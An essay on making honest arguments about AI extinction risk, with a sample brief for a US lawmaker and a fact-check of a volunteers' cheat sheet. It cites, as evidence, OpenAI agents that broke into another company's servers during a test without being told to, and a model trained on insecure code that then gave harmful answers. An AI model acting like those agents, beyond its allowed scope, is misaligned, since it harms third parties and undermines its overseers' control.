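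Some supporters replied that every political movement relies on slogans, and that campaigners can't be fussy about their arguments when the world may be ending. But anyone convinced of a coming catastrophe could say the same, and a group that stops checking its arguments is less likely to find out if it is wrong.

The organizers' better reply was that they wanted sound arguments that were also effective. They doubted that honesty required equal prizes for both sides, since they meant to use the winning entries to reach the public, not to settle the debate. That is reasonable as long as the audience knows it is listening to an advocate. Another commenter suggested paying for refutations of the entries, which would have exposed bad arguments without funding a campaign for the other side.

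The Center for AI Safety's contest drew more than 800 entries, according to its *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*. With help from 29 volunteers, the center chose roughly the best tenth and then fact-checked those entries. It didn't have enough data to rank them, so the contest produced a collection of arguments but little evidence about which ones persuade people.

The checking was necessary. One entry for policymakers said that experts on average estimate a "10-20% (?)" chance of extinction this century. A one-liner can be short and still accurate, as in this 22-word example: "Nearly half of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment."

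### Telling information from manipulation

The dispute suggests that a message informs people when it gives them reasons that would be missing or weaker if the claim were false, and manipulates them when it would work just as well for a false claim.

Another entry was a 1903 prediction in *The New York Times* that flying machines would take between one and ten million years, published less than ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew. The story would support any prediction that respectable people have dismissed, including perpetual motion. A speaker can fairly use it to answer someone who thinks expert doubt settles the matter, but it gives no reason to think AI is dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI reported does give some reason, because OpenAI's agents went outside their test.

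Clear sentences and a confident voice help false claims as much as true ones. An honest speaker can still use them, as long as they help present a real reason rather than replace it. The same applies to fear, so a frightening account of something that happened can inform people, while ominous music behind a picture of a data center can't.

A message can pass this test and still mislead by leaving things out, so the speaker should also ask whether the listener would feel cheated on learning the rest. García Martínez of ControlAI similarly advises speakers not to change the message to suit the audience, and not to make arguments that other people can't repeat.

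One commenter on the competition proposed measuring understanding by asking people afterwards to describe the views of those who worry about AI, then checking how accurate their descriptions are. A campaigner could try this informally after a briefing by asking a lawmaker's aide to explain the argument back. If the aide thinks the argument is that chatbots hate people, the briefing has failed, even if it alarmed the aide.

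### A one-page brief

The sample below is for a member of the US Congress who has heard of ChatGPT but not of the argument for extinction risk.

1. **Claim.** AI companies are trying to build systems far more capable than people. Nobody has shown how to keep such systems under control, and some experts think that losing control could end in human extinction.
2. **Expert source.** In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computer science's highest prize for their work on AI.
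3. **Paper.** Researchers trained an AI model to write insecure code, and it sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.
4. **Something to see.** Attached is the first page of OpenAI's report on how its agents broke into another company's servers during a test in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.
5. **Best counterargument.** Nobody has shown that an AI system could overpower humanity, and strict rules could hold back useful technology because of a danger that may never come. That is a good reason to start with rules that would reveal how large the danger is.
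6. **Request.** Please support a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents and let independent experts test their most capable models before release.

The claim contains "could" and "some experts" because the evidence doesn't support anything stronger. "AI will kill us all" would need a source that settles the question, and even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves it open. "AI poses risks" would be easy to defend but too vague to be useful, because it also covers minor harms such as spam.

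The signatures cited in the second line show that these people thought the danger deserved priority, but not that they would support this particular law. The three company heads sell AI, so the brief adds two scientists.

If a lawmaker asks for a figure, the 22-word sentence about the 2023 survey is a better answer than the estimate of more than 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who is more pessimistic than the typical researcher. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also called the risk from present models low. He is worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves, but a lawmaker who hears only the number may think he means the chatbot on their phone. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is more useful than his estimate, because it supports the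 first line.

The *Nature* paper supports the claim that training can have unintended effects, but not the claim that ordinary chatbots behave this way. "Sometimes" is deliberately vague because the rate varies widely, but the speaker should have the 20% and 6% figures for GPT-4o ready in case an aide asks.

A page from OpenAI's report may look dull next to a robot dog, but it is an embarrassing admission by the company, and the lawmaker can keep it and check it. It shows that agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to, but not that people would lose a more serious contest with them. The sentence about safeguards has to stay in, because an industry lobbyist will certainly mention it, and the lawmaker should not hear it first from the lobbyist.

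Serious people hold the counterargument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues for limited rules while people find out whether the evidence justifies stronger ones, and warns that being willing to take any action, however extreme, leads to backlash. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in how strict the rules are, and he wrote the essay before the attack on Hugging Face. His argument is still good enough to need an answer. The brief's answer supports testing and reporting but would not justify a ban.

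Campaigners who want a ban should ask for one openly and write a different fifth line. They would have to argue that clear evidence may come too late to act on, which is a harder case to make. If they presented incident reports as the whole goal while privately seeing them as a first step towards a ban, they would fail the test about feeling cheated.

The requested law is meant only to help the government learn of dangerous behavior sooner, and nothing in the brief proves that it would prevent extinction. The request names two provisions instead of a bill because bills that haven't passed by early January 2027 lapse with the current Congress. García Martínez also advises campaigners to decide beforehand what they can give up, so that they don't lose the whole request over a minor detail. In this case the testers must be independent, but the campaigner could probably compromise on which department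 employs them.

### Whether to include the counterargument

Including an objection looks risky. The first round of the AI Impacts poll listed counterarguments without answering them, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

Older research suggests that the missing answers may have been the problem. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled decades of experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also include opposing arguments. Outside advertising, two-sided messages were on average somewhat more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refuted the opposing arguments, and somewhat less persuasive if they only mentioned them.

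Both differences were small, and the experiments covered topics much more familiar than AI extinction. But the results fit common sense, since a speaker who raises an objection without answering it gives the audience an argument for the other side.

The benefit may grow when an opponent speaks next, as a lobbyist usually will. Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis tested this in an experiment published in 1953. Participants heard a recorded program arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One version gave only the supporting arguments, and another also discussed opposing ones. At first the two versions persuaded people about equally. A week later some participants heard the case for the other side. Among them, the effect of the one-sided version almost disappeared, while most of the effect of the two-sided version remained.

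That should appeal to campaigners, but it also means a two-sided message can protect a false belief. An advocate can look fair-minded by rebutting a weak objection, such as "Some people say computers can't be evil", which no informed critic relies on. An honest two-sided message presents the objection that critics themselves think is strongest, in words they would accept.

Sometimes the speaker won't have a complete answer. If a lawmaker asks why a model trained on human writing wouldn't absorb human values, the truthful reply is that it may absorb some, but nobody can yet check whether those values would hold in a much more capable system. O'Keefe's results suggest that this reply could make the case somewhat less persuasive. But the competition's critics were worried about speakers leaving out serious objections because they have no neat answer. García Martínez thinks lawmakers trust people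 who admit the limits of their expertise, since so many visitors to Parliament sound certain.

### Checking a volunteers' cheat sheet

We can apply the same checks to real campaign material. Alon Torres' website, which hosts the *AI Safety Briefing*, also offers volunteers a *Meeting Cheat Sheet* to use while talking to lawmakers. Much of the sheet's advice is good, such as saying "I don't know" when that is true and keeping the same message for every audience, but several of its factual claims need correcting.

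| On the sheet | What the evidence supports | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| "140+ congressional briefings" | 140 briefings in the UK, none of them with Congress | "140 briefings of UK lawmakers and their staff" |
| "1 in 3 took a public stance" | About 1 in 3 in the first 70 or so briefings, and about 1 in 2 by the time there were 140 | "About half signed a statement after a briefing" |
| "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe" | One chief executive's estimate, which includes misuse of AI by people | "Anthropic's chief executive sees a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe for civilization, including through misuse" |
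| "Even the floor is 10%" | Many experts give figures well below 10% | "Nearly half of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance" of extinction or similar disempowerment |

The word "congressional" is probably a slip, because another heading on the same sheet correctly credits the advice to ControlAI's "140+ briefings". The error still matters to an American volunteer because García Martínez mostly met politicians, whereas campaigners in Washington mostly meet staff. The advice may work there too, but these briefings aren't evidence that it does. The second mistake makes the campaign look less successful than it was, which also suggests carelessness rather than deceit.

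The probability takes longer to trace. Cryptorank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* reproduces an account, apparently from 2023, of an interview in which Dario Amodei gave the 10–25% range, which covered both AI systems going wrong and people, organizations or states misusing them. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Windows Central turned this into a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

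Amodei reaffirmed the range in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, this time for "civilizational collapse", according to the summary that accompanies the transcript *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The cheat sheet's numbers and attribution are therefore correct, but a volunteer who presents the range as the chance of extinction would be misquoting him, because a collapse could leave billions of people alive.

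The *AI Safety Briefing*, the leaflet that lawmakers keep, makes a bigger mistake. It correctly attributes the range to Amodei on the first page, but on the last page it credits it to "the CEOs building these systems". The leaflet includes no such estimate from any other chief executive.

News reports make this kind of mistake easy. In September 2026 Axios put Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction next to Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly. Axios explained that "doom" is a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe, but someone who copies only the numbers will lose that explanation. A campaigner's notes should record the name, outcome and year beside every percentage.

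The sheet's worst error is "Even the floor is 10%", because it comes in the suggested reply to the objection that experts disagree. According to the sheet, they disagree only about whether the risk is 10% or 50%, and how soon it will come. But in the 2023 survey, the median answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put the chance below 0.01%. A lawmaker who knows of one such skeptic will have good reason to doubt the rest of the page.

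Two smaller claims also need attention. The sheet puts developers' understanding of their AI systems at "~3%", without a source or an explanation of what the percentage measures. A volunteer should drop the figure and say that developers can't fully explain how their systems reach their answers. The sheet also claims that OpenAI's board tried to "slow down" and that others overrode it within days. But when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. His quick return still supports the point that a board may be unable to restrain a company.

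The sheet doesn't need the false floor, which it uses to set up the line that nobody would board an airplane with a 10% chance of crashing. Hardly anyone would board one with a 1% chance either. A volunteer could say, "Experts disagree, and many think the chance is small. How small would it have to be before you'd let your family fly?"

Even then, the volunteer should check the recording before attributing the airplane comparison to Amodei. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes a version from the June interview that seems to merge the interviewer's words with his. A lawmaker may also point out that a passenger can avoid a crash by staying at home, but a country that stops building AI is still exposed to whatever other countries build. The volunteer will need an answer to that as well, most likely an international agreement.
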